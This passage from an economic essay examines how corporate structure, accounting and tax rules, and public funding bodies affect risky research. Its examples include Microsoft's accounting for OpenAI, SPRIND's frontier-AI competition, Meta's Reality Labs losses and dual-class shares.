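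The fall came from mergers that joined different lines of business. Companies acquired by a firm in their own line showed no fall. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its divisions, as Seru's explanation predicts. Inventors did not leave at a higher rate than those in the comparison group, but the impact of the average inventor's patents fell by more than half.

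The buyers' profits and market value did not suffer. Alliances and joint ventures increased after the mergers, and Seru suggests that research done through them made up for some of the loss. The published version of *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to let divisions control their own research budgets. Sah and Stiglitz thought a similar arrangement would need a firm promise from top management.

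The findings on cancer drugs and on Seru's mergers can be reconciled. A Phase II trial measures how many patients' tumours shrank, so headquarters can compare drugs by their results. Early research rarely produces results that are so easy to compare. Moving money between projects is therefore likely to help when managers can judge the results, and to encourage safe choices when they can't. Managers in AI labs face the same problem when they divide computing power among research teams.

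Other research on conglomerates is more positive. Koh, Wang and You (2020) also found that acquired companies became less innovative, but conglomerates were more productive in innovation than single-business companies and spent less on research. Conglomerates with related technologies, or with senior executives who coordinated the work, did better than others. *Technology Conglomeration, Strategic Alliances, and Corporate Innovation* reports that companies active in several fast-moving technologies produce more novel or influential patents. Companies choose how widely to diversify, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about cause than Seru's mergers, but they suggest that joining lines of business does less harm when each can use the other's knowledge.

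### Size and the kind of innovation

Large companies may also choose different projects because they profit from different ones. Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a method that makes each car $1 cheaper to build, which is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell 10,000 cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Large companies therefore gain more from improving how they make things, and both patents and older surveys show that they do more of this kind of research. Such improvements rarely appear in counts of new products, so those counts make large companies look less inventive than they are.

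Large companies also have less to gain from a new product that would take sales from an existing one. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that this may be why Google underinvested in the technology behind ChatGPT, which threatened its income from search advertising. They also describe a comparison of inventors with similar records, in which those who moved to large, established companies earned 13% more but produced 6% fewer patent applications than those who moved to young ones. The large companies may have directed these inventors to work that did not threaten existing products. This incentive would work against a radical project even if the project were nearly certain to succeed, so it is separate from any dislike of risk.

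Some of the strongest evidence that size helps innovation comes from the wave of mergers that created companies such as U.S. Steel and DuPont between 1895 and 1904. In *Factories of Ideas?*, Creanza (2025) compared merged companies with similar ones that stayed separate. Among companies that already had patents, merging led to about six more patents a year, roughly a fourfold increase, and six times as many breakthroughs, meaning patents that were both novel and influential. Merged companies were more likely to set up research laboratories, and inventors became more productive after joining a company that had one.

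The mergers raised the number of breakthroughs in the American economy by 13% between 1905 and 1940. The increase was 30% in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics, while breakthroughs in other fields fell by nearly 7%. Four in five of these mergers joined only direct competitors, the kind of merger that did not reduce novelty in Seru's data. They also happened when corporate laboratories were new. Because the mergers gave companies market power as well as size, Creanza cannot tell which paid for the laboratories.

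## Accounting, tax and public-spending rules

Premise 4 is that accounting, tax and public-spending rules add to the pressure on managers to avoid risky projects. For a company, the most important of these rules determine when research spending reduces its reported profit and its tax bill. They treat $1 billion spent on the company's own researchers quite differently from $1 billion spent on shares in an outside laboratory.

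### Research inside the company

American companies follow standards written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body. Since 1975 it has required them to expense nearly all research and development, which means subtracting the cost from profit in the year they incur it. The alternative is to capitalise the cost, as companies do with a building, by recording an asset and subtracting part of its cost from profit in each year of its useful life. The treatment is the same whatever a research project's chance of success, as the open textbook *Accounting for Research and Development* explains.

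According to Sinning's dissertation on the rule, the board chose expensing because the future benefits of individual projects are so uncertain. That reasoning applies to projects taken one at a time. A company with 200 projects might be able to predict their combined return fairly well, as a large venture fund hopes to, but it still has to expense them all.

Expensing makes failed research less visible to shareholders. The company subtracts a project's cost from profit in the year it spends the money, so it has no further loss to report if the project later fails. A successful project with the same cost would have reduced that year's profit by the same amount. Shareholders see one total for research and cannot tell which projects failed without other information. They are much more likely to notice a sharp rise in the total.

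An AI lab's own chips reduce profit more gradually than its researchers' salaries do. If a company could use a machine for something else after a project, it capitalises the cost and spreads it over the machine's useful life. Otherwise, it expenses the whole cost at once. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft counts the cost of training AI models as a research expense but spreads the cost of servers over two to six years. Servers that cost $1 billion and lasted five years would reduce profit by $200 million a year. If the project failed, the company could give the machines to another team without reporting a loss.

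Companies in most other countries follow IFRS accounting standards. These also require companies to expense research, but companies must capitalise development costs once a project passes several tests, including that it will probably bring future economic benefits. A project that will probably fail cannot pass that test, so its costs are usually expensed, as in the United States. If a project passes and later fails, the company has to write off the asset, which is worse for the manager who approved it.

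It is less clear whether expensing has reduced research. Critics of the American rule argued that it would hurt small companies that had previously capitalised their research. *The economic effects of FASB Statement No. 2* predicted that companies run by hired managers would cut research more than those run by their owners, because hired managers dislike risk more. In early tests, Horwitz and Kolodny found that small companies forced to change their accounting cut research, while Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott found no clear effect among larger ones.

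### Shares in someone else's laboratory

A company that buys shares in a start-up exchanges cash for an asset, so the purchase does not immediately change its profit. How it accounts for the shares afterwards depends mainly on how much influence it has over the start-up.

FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2020-01* (2020) describes a rule that lets a company record a stake in an unlisted start-up at cost if it has little influence over the start-up. The company must reduce that figure if the stake has lost value, and must revalue the stake if it learns that someone has bought the same or similar shares at a different price in an orderly sale. These changes count towards profit even though the company has sold nothing. If the start-up lists on a stock exchange, the company uses the market price from then on.

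A company with significant influence over a start-up must generally use the equity method. It reports its share of the start-up's profit or loss as part of its own result and adjusts the recorded value of its stake to match, under the rule quoted in Deloitte's *Equity Method Earnings and Losses*. If it owns a quarter of a start-up that loses $400 million, its own profit falls by $100 million. It normally stops reporting losses once they have used up the recorded value of the stake and any further support it has given or promised, according to Deloitte's *Equity Method Losses That Exceed the Investor’s Equity Method Investment Carrying Amount*. It cannot revalue the stake just because another investor has paid more for similar shares.

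Accountants generally presume that an investor with at least 20% of the votes has significant influence and that one with less does not. But Deloitte's *Other Indicators of Significant Influence* lists other possible signs of influence, including a seat on the board, large transactions between the two companies, and dependence on one another's technology. The equity method covers only ordinary shares and securities that closely resemble them, so an investor with preferred shares, which have first claim on the money if the start-up closes, may be able to avoid it. If the investor controls the start-up, it must include all the start-up's costs in its own accounts, much as if its own staff had done the research.

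Accounting rules favour hands-off investing. A company that buys less than 20% of a start-up and stays off its board can usually avoid reporting the start-up's yearly losses, while one that supervises the start-up closely may have to report its share of them.

### Following $1 billion through the accounts

Suppose a company puts $1 billion into AI research in one of three ways:

- It spends $500 million a year for two years on its own researchers and rented computing power.
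- It buys 10% of a start-up for $1 billion.
- It buys 25% of a smaller start-up for $1 billion, and that start-up loses $1.2 billion in each of the next two years.

At the end of the second year, the research either fails completely or is worth five times what the company paid. If it succeeds, each start-up sells new shares at five times the original price, and the smaller one raises $5 billion. The table shows the effect on the company's profit before tax.

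| | Year 1 | Year 2 if it fails | Year 2 if it succeeds | Two-year total if it fails | Two-year total if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | −$500m | −$500m | −$500m | −$1,000m | −$1,000m |
| 10% stake | $0 | −$1,000m | +$4,000m | −$1,000m | +$4,000m |
| 25% stake | −$300m | −$700m | +$620m | −$1,000m | +$320m |

The company's share of the start-up's losses, $300 million a year, reduces the recorded value of its 25% stake to $400 million by the end of the second year. If the start-up closes, the company writes off the remaining $400 million. If it succeeds, it sells new shares, which reduces the company's stake from 25% to 20%. Accountants treat this as though the company had sold a fifth of its stake. The company gives up $80 million, a fifth of the recorded value, and gains $1 billion, its 20% share of the $5 billion raised. The resulting gain of $920 million falls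 to $620 million after the year's share of losses. The stake is then worth $5 billion but recorded at $1.32 billion.

Failure costs $1 billion on every route, but the routes differ in when the loss reduces profit. The 10% stake has no effect on profit for a year and then causes the largest single loss in the table. A manager who wanted to protect this year's profit would prefer the stake, while one who feared an embarrassing announcement might prefer to do the research in-house, where nobody outside would see a separate loss.

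In-house research looks the same in a company's accounts after two years whether it has succeeded or failed. Any benefit appears only later, when the company sells something or cuts its costs. In-house research also reduces operating profit, the usual measure of how well the business is doing, while the company reports gains and losses on minority stakes separately.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses

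Microsoft is the best-known example of the third route. It has promised OpenAI $13 billion, and by June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of that and owned about 25% of the company. Microsoft uses the equity method, but the share of assets it would be entitled to if OpenAI closed differs from its ownership stake. Each period it therefore calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and reports the change in that amount as a gain or loss.

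| Year to June | Effect of OpenAI on Microsoft's profit before tax | Microsoft's total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −$1.5 billion | $88.1 billion |
| 2025 | −$4.8 billion | $101.8 billion |
| 2026 | +$6.5 billion | $133.7 billion |

The gains and losses over these three years almost cancel out. Most of the 2026 gain came from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake and produced the same kind of gain as in the example above.

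OpenAI reduced Microsoft's profit most in the quarter just before the reorganisation. Microsoft reported that OpenAI had cut its profit after tax for July to September 2025 by $3.1 billion, from $30.8 billion to $27.7 billion, compared with a reduction of $523 million a year earlier. Yet on the earnings call for that quarter, Microsoft told analysts that it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. For the next quarter, it reported that OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to its profit. By the quarter to September 2026, the effect had shrunk to $207 million, out of a profit of $36.6 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

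Microsoft's shares fell almost 4% in late trading after the $3.1 billion OpenAI loss became public. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company also told analysts that day that it would raise capital spending again, so the fall does not show that shareholders were reacting to the loss.

Outsiders also struggled to interpret the $3.1 billion figure. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* inferred OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's figures, which works only if Microsoft recorded about 27% of that loss. The estimate is rough because the $3.1 billion is after tax and Microsoft calculates its share from what it would be entitled to if OpenAI closed.

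Microsoft softens the effect by publishing a second profit figure that leaves OpenAI out. Microsoft (2026) reports that profit for the year to June 2026 rose by 31% under the standard rules and by 22% without OpenAI. The adjustment removes gains as well as losses, so Microsoft accepts a less favourable figure in years when OpenAI adds to its profit, to keep investors' attention on its main business.

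The reported losses also leave out what OpenAI pays Microsoft, mostly for computing power. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that the figure reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Some of OpenAI's costs are therefore sales for Microsoft, a source of income that an ordinary venture investor doesn't have. These sales count towards Microsoft's operating profit, but its share of OpenAI's losses does not.

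### Gains on other stakes

When companies can revalue a stake, the effect on profit can be much larger. *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 from stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic. In the next quarter, it lost $8.7 billion on its stakes. *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*, from the investment site Insider Monkey, puts Amazon's second-quarter gain at $53.4 billion before tax. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its stake in Anthropic in the same quarter.

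The third-quarter loss contributed to a 24% fall in Alphabet's profit after tax, while its operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in late trading, but 凤凰网 attributes this to revenue and adjusted earnings below forecasts.

Failed stakes have cost these companies little by comparison. Microsoft wrote down its equity investments by $951 million in the year to June 2025 and by $152 million in the year after, less than 1% of its profit in each case. These figures include investments outside AI. A general fall in AI valuations could lead to much larger write-downs.

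### Tax deductions for research

Tax rules can also make research more expensive by delaying the deduction for its cost. Until 2022, a company in the United States could subtract its research costs from its taxable income in the year it paid them. Under a 2017 law, companies then had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad. Because the period started in the middle of the first year, a company could deduct only 10% of its domestic costs that year, 20% in each of the next four, and the last 10% in the sixth.

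For a profitable company that spent $1 billion on domestic research, the first-year deduction fell from $1 billion to $100 million. At the federal tax rate of 21%, it owed an extra $189 million that year. Later deductions made up for this, so the lasting cost was only the delay, worth about $36 million at an 8% annual discount rate. That is under 4% of the research spending, which would rarely change the decision on a project with an average return of twice its cost. The delay could matter much more to a company short of cash. One with $100 million in sales and $100 million of domestic research spending would have made no profit but owed nearly $19 million in tax.

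The law also required a company that abandoned a project to keep spreading the deduction for its remaining cost, as if the work had continued. Successful projects faced the same delay, so the rule made all research more expensive. A neolab with no revenue would usually owe no tax under either system, so the change mainly affected companies that already had sales.

In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year. Companies could also deduct their remaining domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024, either all at once or over two years. They must still deduct the cost of research abroad over 15 years.

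The best evidence on the rule's effect comes from *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, by Cowx, Lester and Nessa. They found that the rule sharply raised companies' tax payments but did not clearly reduce research spending across affected companies as a whole. The most research-intensive companies did cut back, as did some that operated only in the United States or were short of cash. The study measured how much research companies did, not how risky it was, so it cannot show whether they cut their most speculative projects first.

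Tax rules now favour in-house research when a project fails. A profitable company that loses $1 billion on its own domestic research can deduct the whole loss from its taxable income, which saves $210 million in tax. If it loses $1 billion on a minority stake, it can generally use the loss only against gains on other investments, and only within a few years. Accounting rules favour small stakes, since they do not reduce reported profit unless they lose value.

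### Why public bodies fund cautiously

Public bodies usually depend on money that a legislature grants each year. US law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet provided, so an agency that wants to support a laboratory for five years must either set aside the full amount at the start or make the later years conditional on future budgets. Conditional funding resembles staged financing, except that the next payment may depend on a budget negotiation as well as on the laboratory's results. Money that an agency does not commit in time usually expires, so officials have little reason to save some for a better idea next year.

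Officials must also show that spending is worthwhile. In Britain, the accounting officer, the senior official responsible for a department's money, must be satisfied that a proposal is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. If a minister wants to go ahead with a proposal that fails these tests, the official can ask for a written instruction. A project that will probably fail can still be good value if the potential benefit is large enough, but the official, like a corporate manager, has to defend an estimate of the odds that nobody can check.

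Procurement law is also hard to apply to research, because it normally requires an agency to describe what it wants, invite bids and choose between them on published criteria. A losing bidder can challenge the decision. These rules work well for desks or roads, but an agency cannot describe in detail a research result that nobody has achieved. For this reason, European Union law exempts many research contracts from the rules, as long as the agency does not keep all the benefits or does not pay the whole cost.

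Auditors then examine what the agency bought. Suppose an official spends €100 million on 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of producing €200 million in benefits. The expected total benefit is €200 million, twice the cost, but there is a 36% chance that every project fails and a 74% chance that at least 19 do. An auditor can list the failures and ask why the official approved them. If the official had rejected all 20, there would be no failures to investigate, and nobody would know which project might have succeeded. Officials can therefore protect their careers by rejecting projects that would, on average, benefit the public.

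This describes an incentive rather than a prohibition. Agencies fund uncertain research all the time, though sometimes by accident, as with Capecchi's NIH grant.

### Laws that loosen the rules

For decades, the United States has exempted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, from some hiring and contracting rules. Congress lets DARPA hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil-service process for terms of up to four years, which it can extend by two. Programme managers who expect to leave soon have less reason to protect a long government career by avoiding failure. Since 1989, DARPA has also been able to use "other transactions", agreements that are neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants and are therefore exempt from most standard contracting rules. These let it negotiate terms for each project and tie payments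 to technical progress.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 includes a section on tolerance to failure, which lets the agency, ARIA, give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. Officials can cite this section if an auditor asks why so many projects failed, though it does not protect careless decisions. The government also exempted ARIA's research purchases from the usual procurement rules and left the agency outside freedom-of-information law. The national auditor still checks its accounts.

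Germany set up SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in December 2019 to close a gap in public funding, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023). SPRIND mainly financed projects by creating companies that it wholly owned, then asking ministries for loans that the companies had to repay. A statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, quotes the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, comparing this to trying to jump with lead on one's feet. The arrangement suited high-risk research badly, because most projects would fail and leave an unpaid loan, and founders would not own the company if it succeeded.

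The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), the text of the law that followed, made several changes:

- The budget can let SPRIND manage up to 30% of its innovation funding itself, which allows it to carry that money over from one year to the next.
- SPRIND can buy up to 25% of a company without the federal government's consent. For larger stakes, the finance ministry has four weeks to object, after which the law treats its silence as consent.
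- Half the income from selling stakes or intellectual property should go back into SPRIND's funding for breakthroughs.
- SPRIND can let its own staff earn more than comparable federal employees if there are compelling reasons. The same applies to staff at the companies it funds, for the first five years.

The third change gives SPRIND, a public body, a little of a venture fund's ability to cover failures with earnings from successes. If a project earns more than the government spent on it, the budget can also let SPRIND manage the whole surplus. But most of the agency's money still follows the normal yearly rules. The research ministry supervises its procedures, and the federal audit office can still inspect it.

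An interest group argued in its entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's public register of lobbying, that SPRIND's large budget called for regular checks on spending and published criteria for its decisions. It also wanted the law to distinguish breakthroughs clearly from ordinary innovations. An agency that expects most projects to fail could indeed use that expectation to excuse poor choices. The law required an evaluation of SPRIND's funding by the end of 2024 and an evaluation of the ministry's supervision of SPRIND by January 2026.

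### Public money for competing AI teams

SPRIND is now using its freedom to fund several frontier-AI teams in competition. In July 2026 it announced ten finalists for its €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge, which runs for two years in three stages (SPRIND, 2026).

| Stage | Maximum number of teams | Maximum for each team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
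| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3, ending in autumn 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million. Funding all ten teams to that level would cost €265 million, so dropping teams along the way saves more than half the money. This works like a venture investor's staged financing, with a jury in place of the investor. Unlike an investor, the jury can keep only six teams after the first stage, even if eight look promising.

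The entry rules for SPRIND's Next Frontier AI competition favour high-variance bets. Each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) excludes small improvements to existing designs. *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (SPRIND, 2026) lists Weight Space Labs and Continuous Intelligence among the teams. The approaches in the competition range from AI for robots to a model that learns from the internal settings of other neural networks instead of from text. SPRIND also runs a robotics competition through Next Frontier, with up to €90 million for as many as 15 teams over three years.

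Unlike a venture fund, SPRIND takes no shares in the competition's teams. If one became worth €100 billion, Germany might benefit through jobs and taxes, but the agency's budget would gain nothing directly, so it could not use gains from successful teams to cover losses on the others. The sums are also small for this field. The whole programme costs less than the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised in a single round. SPRIND is paying for early experiments and describes its money as a launchpad. It plans to help up to three winners raise as much as €1 billion each from public and private investors, leaving the largest investments to them.

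### Prohibition, appearance and steering

No accounting or tax rule described here stops a company from funding research that will probably fail. The accounting rules make a sudden increase in such research look bad, but while the work is under way they do not make a failing project look worse than a successful one. Their clearest effect is to make small stakes in outside laboratories attractive, because a company can fund years of losses there without reducing its operating profit. Companies may have better reasons for buying these stakes, and the evidence here does not show how often accounting decides the matter. Since 2025, tax has favoured doing the research in-house in the United States, though the difference is modest compared with the possible gains from a successful project.

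Premise 4 is stronger for public bodies. Before 2023, German budget law made it hard for SPRIND to buy an ordinary minority stake in a start-up or to match the salaries researchers could earn elsewhere, and in most countries yearly budgets make it difficult to commit funds for the long term. Yet legislatures can change these rules, as the United States, Britain and Germany have done, and SPRIND's competition shows that a public agency can back ten speculative AI teams while expecting to drop at least seven. The remaining obstacle is largely political, because a parliament that allows an agency to fail can still cut its budget after a failure.

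## Large companies that accept large research losses

Some listed companies report research losses of billions of dollars every year and keep spending. They are the strongest evidence against premise 3, but two companies that report the same loss can be taking very different risks. Suppose one spends $20 billion on a single project with a 5% chance of returning 40 times its cost, and another splits $20 billion equally among 200 independent projects, each with the same chance of the same multiple. Both would get back $40 billion on average. The first has a 95% chance of losing its whole investment, while the second, which breaks even with five successes, has a 2.6% chance of losing money.

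Supporters of venture funding claim that large organisations cannot back many long shots and let most of them fail. A company that does this is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than one that loses a fortune on a single project.

### Reality Labs

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses in a division called Reality Labs. The division lost almost $88 billion between late 2020 and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the next quarter, on revenue of $443 million, bringing the total to about $92 billion. The forecasts in the table come from 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026), and the earlier figures come from Meta's annual accounts.

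| Year | Reality Labs' operating loss |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $18–19 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $15 billion |

In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the project and to cut its staff costs by at least 20%. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day that week, and by 64% over the year. Advertising revenue was also shrinking, so Reality Labs doesn't explain the whole fall. In November Meta cut 11,000 jobs. Its shares nearly tripled in 2023, even though Reality Labs lost $2.4 billion more than in 2022.

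Shareholders punished Meta, as premise 3 predicts, and the company responded by cutting jobs. It did not cut Reality Labs as they wanted, because they could not remove Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, who controls most of the votes. The losses also damaged Meta's reputation for spending money well. After its third-quarter 2025 results, Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* described a "scarring" misallocation of capital at Reality Labs that had led investors to doubt Meta's spending on AI, though Morningstar's own analysts thought the shares were undervalued.

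Meta is now moving some of Reality Labs' money into AI, which is why the division's forecast loss for 2027 is lower. Meta has given Reality Labs more than five years and some $90 billion to show that people want computers they wear on their faces. Most venture investors would not wait nearly that long for a start-up with so little revenue. But Reality Labs is one large bet, or two closely related ones, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Meta could run 200 small ones.

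### Other Bets and DeepMind

Alphabet groups its young businesses outside Google under the name Other Bets. The largest is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Other Bets lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The 2026 loss equaled about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit. The group lost about $4 billion or more every year from 2019 to 2024.

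Alphabet has let several of these businesses fail. It closed Makani, which built kites that generated electricity, in 2020, and Loon, which provided internet access from balloons, in 2021. Loon began at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, and Google bought Makani for X in 2013. Astro Teller, who heads X, said in a 2016 talk that it gives bonuses to everyone on a team that ends its own project. This resembles the contract in Manso's model that pays for early failure, and it shows that a listed company can offer similar terms. Teller's account is the main evidence that the bonuses work as intended.

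Other Bets is a small portfolio dominated by Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and has received most of the attention and probably most of the money. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in a February 2026 funding round, more than Other Bets has lost in total since Alphabet began reporting the segment's results separately in 2015. On paper, one success has paid for all the failures inside a listed company, as premise 1 predicts for a venture fund. However, the gain took about 17 years to appear, longer than a typical fund lasts.

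DeepMind is a better test for AI research. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had almost no revenue. Its British accounts record losses of £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, and its parent later waived a debt of about £1.1 billion. During those years, its researchers worked on board games, video games, protein folding and energy use in data centres. Some of this work did not succeed commercially. Two of the researchers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on protein folding.

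Alphabet, a listed company, funded DeepMind's high-variance research for years, which refutes the strong form of premise 3. DeepMind's 2019 loss was less than 2% of Alphabet's profit that year, so shareholders had little reason to notice it. DeepMind reported a profit from 2020, but only because other parts of Alphabet began paying it much more for its research.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure after years of negotiation. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and assigned the combined group to build the Gemini models. Alphabet had tolerated about six years of losses at DeepMind, but it intervened in the research once the work mattered to its main business.

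### Amazon's experiments

In a letter to shareholders published in 2016, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that a company should always take a bet with a 10% chance of paying 100 times its stake, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. He noted that the best hit in baseball scores only four runs, while a business success has no such limit, so a few big winners can pay for many experiments.

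Bezos's example, a 10% chance of a 100x return, has an average return of 10x. A company that made ten such bets would have a 65% chance of at least one success, which would return ten times the cost of all ten. With 20 bets, the chance would be 88%. Venture funds use the same arithmetic, but Bezos was a chief executive writing to public shareholders. In the same letter, he distinguished decisions that a company can easily reverse from those it can't, and wanted individuals or small groups to make the reversible ones quickly. This resembles the champion rule in venture firms.

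In his 2019 letter, Bezos added that failures should grow with the company, and that Amazon would be experimenting on the right scale if it occasionally lost several billion dollars on one project. One of his examples was the Fire phone, which led to a $170 million charge in 2014. Amazon began developing it at about the same time as the Echo, the speaker that runs its voice assistant Alexa, and applied some of the same lessons to both. The Echo sold well, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices division, which includes the Echo, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

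Amazon comes closer than Meta to making many small bets, and its founder did not have voting control. Its shares carry one vote each, and Bezos owned less than a fifth of them when he wrote the 2016 letter. But most of its experiments were new products and services it could test on its own customers, rather than research. Bezos was also describing his own company and could choose which projects to mention.

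The policy seems to have depended partly on Bezos, who stepped down in 2021. Amazon's shares lost half their value in 2022, and his successor, Andy Jassy, cut 27,000 jobs and ended several small ventures, including a delivery robot and a medical service for employers. Some of these ventures had probably failed anyway, and Bezos himself recommended closing failures. The timing still fits the weaker form of premise 3, since experiments are easy to cut when shareholders are unhappy.

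### Capital spending in 2026

The largest sums now go to data centres and the chips inside them. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists spending plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a forecast that spending across the sector will almost double to $790 billion in 2026 and reach $1.2 trillion in 2027.

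Buying this equipment reduces profit slowly but immediately reduces free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations generated $32.8 billion and its capital spending was $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026) cites an analyst's observation that this was the first quarter of negative free cash flow since Meta's stock market listing. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, compared with long-term debt of $83.7 billion in June (Meta, 2026).

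Investors have reacted badly to some of this spending, even when the business was doing well. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 beat forecasts by 2.2%, but its shares dipped as free cash flow turned negative and the company raised its spending plans. Meta's revenue and adjusted earnings also beat forecasts in October. Its shares rose more than 5% in late trading, then ended the next day down 7%. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about capital spending. A judge's order on the day of the results that Meta pay $25 billion in penalties over a data privacy scandal may also have contributed.

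A week later, Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value in one day, its worst day since listing in 2004. Its capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but analysts told Hong that the search business had caused the fall. If they are right, the largest drop of the autumn had little to do with investment in AI.

None of these companies has cut its plans in response. Meta told investors that it expected to "continue investing aggressively". Alphabet has made commitments of $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments are legally binding, so shareholders who objected next year could not quickly reverse them.

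This spending shows that shareholders will let managers spend enormous sums before the returns are clear. It is weaker evidence about high-variance research, because a data centre keeps much of its value when a particular AI project fails. The spending is also closer to one bet than to many, because all four companies will suffer if demand for computing falls short.

The companies may also be losing the financial independence that made such spending possible. A company that pays for research from its own profits can ignore unhappy shareholders for a while, but it cannot ignore the people it asks for new money. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, calculates that Meta might have to start raising hundreds of billions as early as autumn 2026.

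### Keeping control of the votes

Some companies protect their managers by issuing shares with different numbers of votes. Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) lists seven holding companies whose Class B shares give them 56.1% of the votes, although they own about 12% of all the shares. Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of the votes in total, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him even if they all agree.

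Selling many new voting shares would eventually end that majority. Meta is therefore creating non-voting Class C shares, which it can sell to raise money, give to employees or use to buy other companies. From January 2027, every holder of a Class A or Class B share is due to receive one Class C share. A committee of independent directors recommended the change, but the only shareholder approval came from Zuckerberg's holding companies, in writing and without a meeting. Meta proposed a similar change in 2016 and dropped it the following year, shortly before a trial in a shareholder lawsuit.

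Paying for AI was probably only one reason for Meta's new class of nonvoting shares. *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) presents them mainly as a way to pay for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control. But *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his voting majority. The new class would also let Zuckerberg sell shares to pay a possible Californian wealth tax without giving up votes.

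Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, goes further by separating control from ownership. According to Fortune's report on the filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost every matter except the election of most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects that majority. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it.

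Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would keep the special vote after doing so. Zuckerberg's control, by contrast, comes from shares he owns, so he loses heavily if Meta wastes money. Being able to keep control with a much smaller stake frees Anthropic's founders from pressure to produce quick profits, but it gives public shareholders less assurance that the people making the decisions will share the losses.

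Founder control helps explain Meta's spending on Reality Labs, but companies can spend heavily without it. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest spenders on data centres, have one vote for each share. Founder control also protects only the people at the top. A researcher or middle manager at Meta who wants to try something unusual still has to persuade superiors and can still lose a job if it fails. Shares with extra votes can therefore make it easy to pursue an idea the founder believes in without helping staff pursue the many ideas the founder doesn't know about.

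### Separate units and outside money

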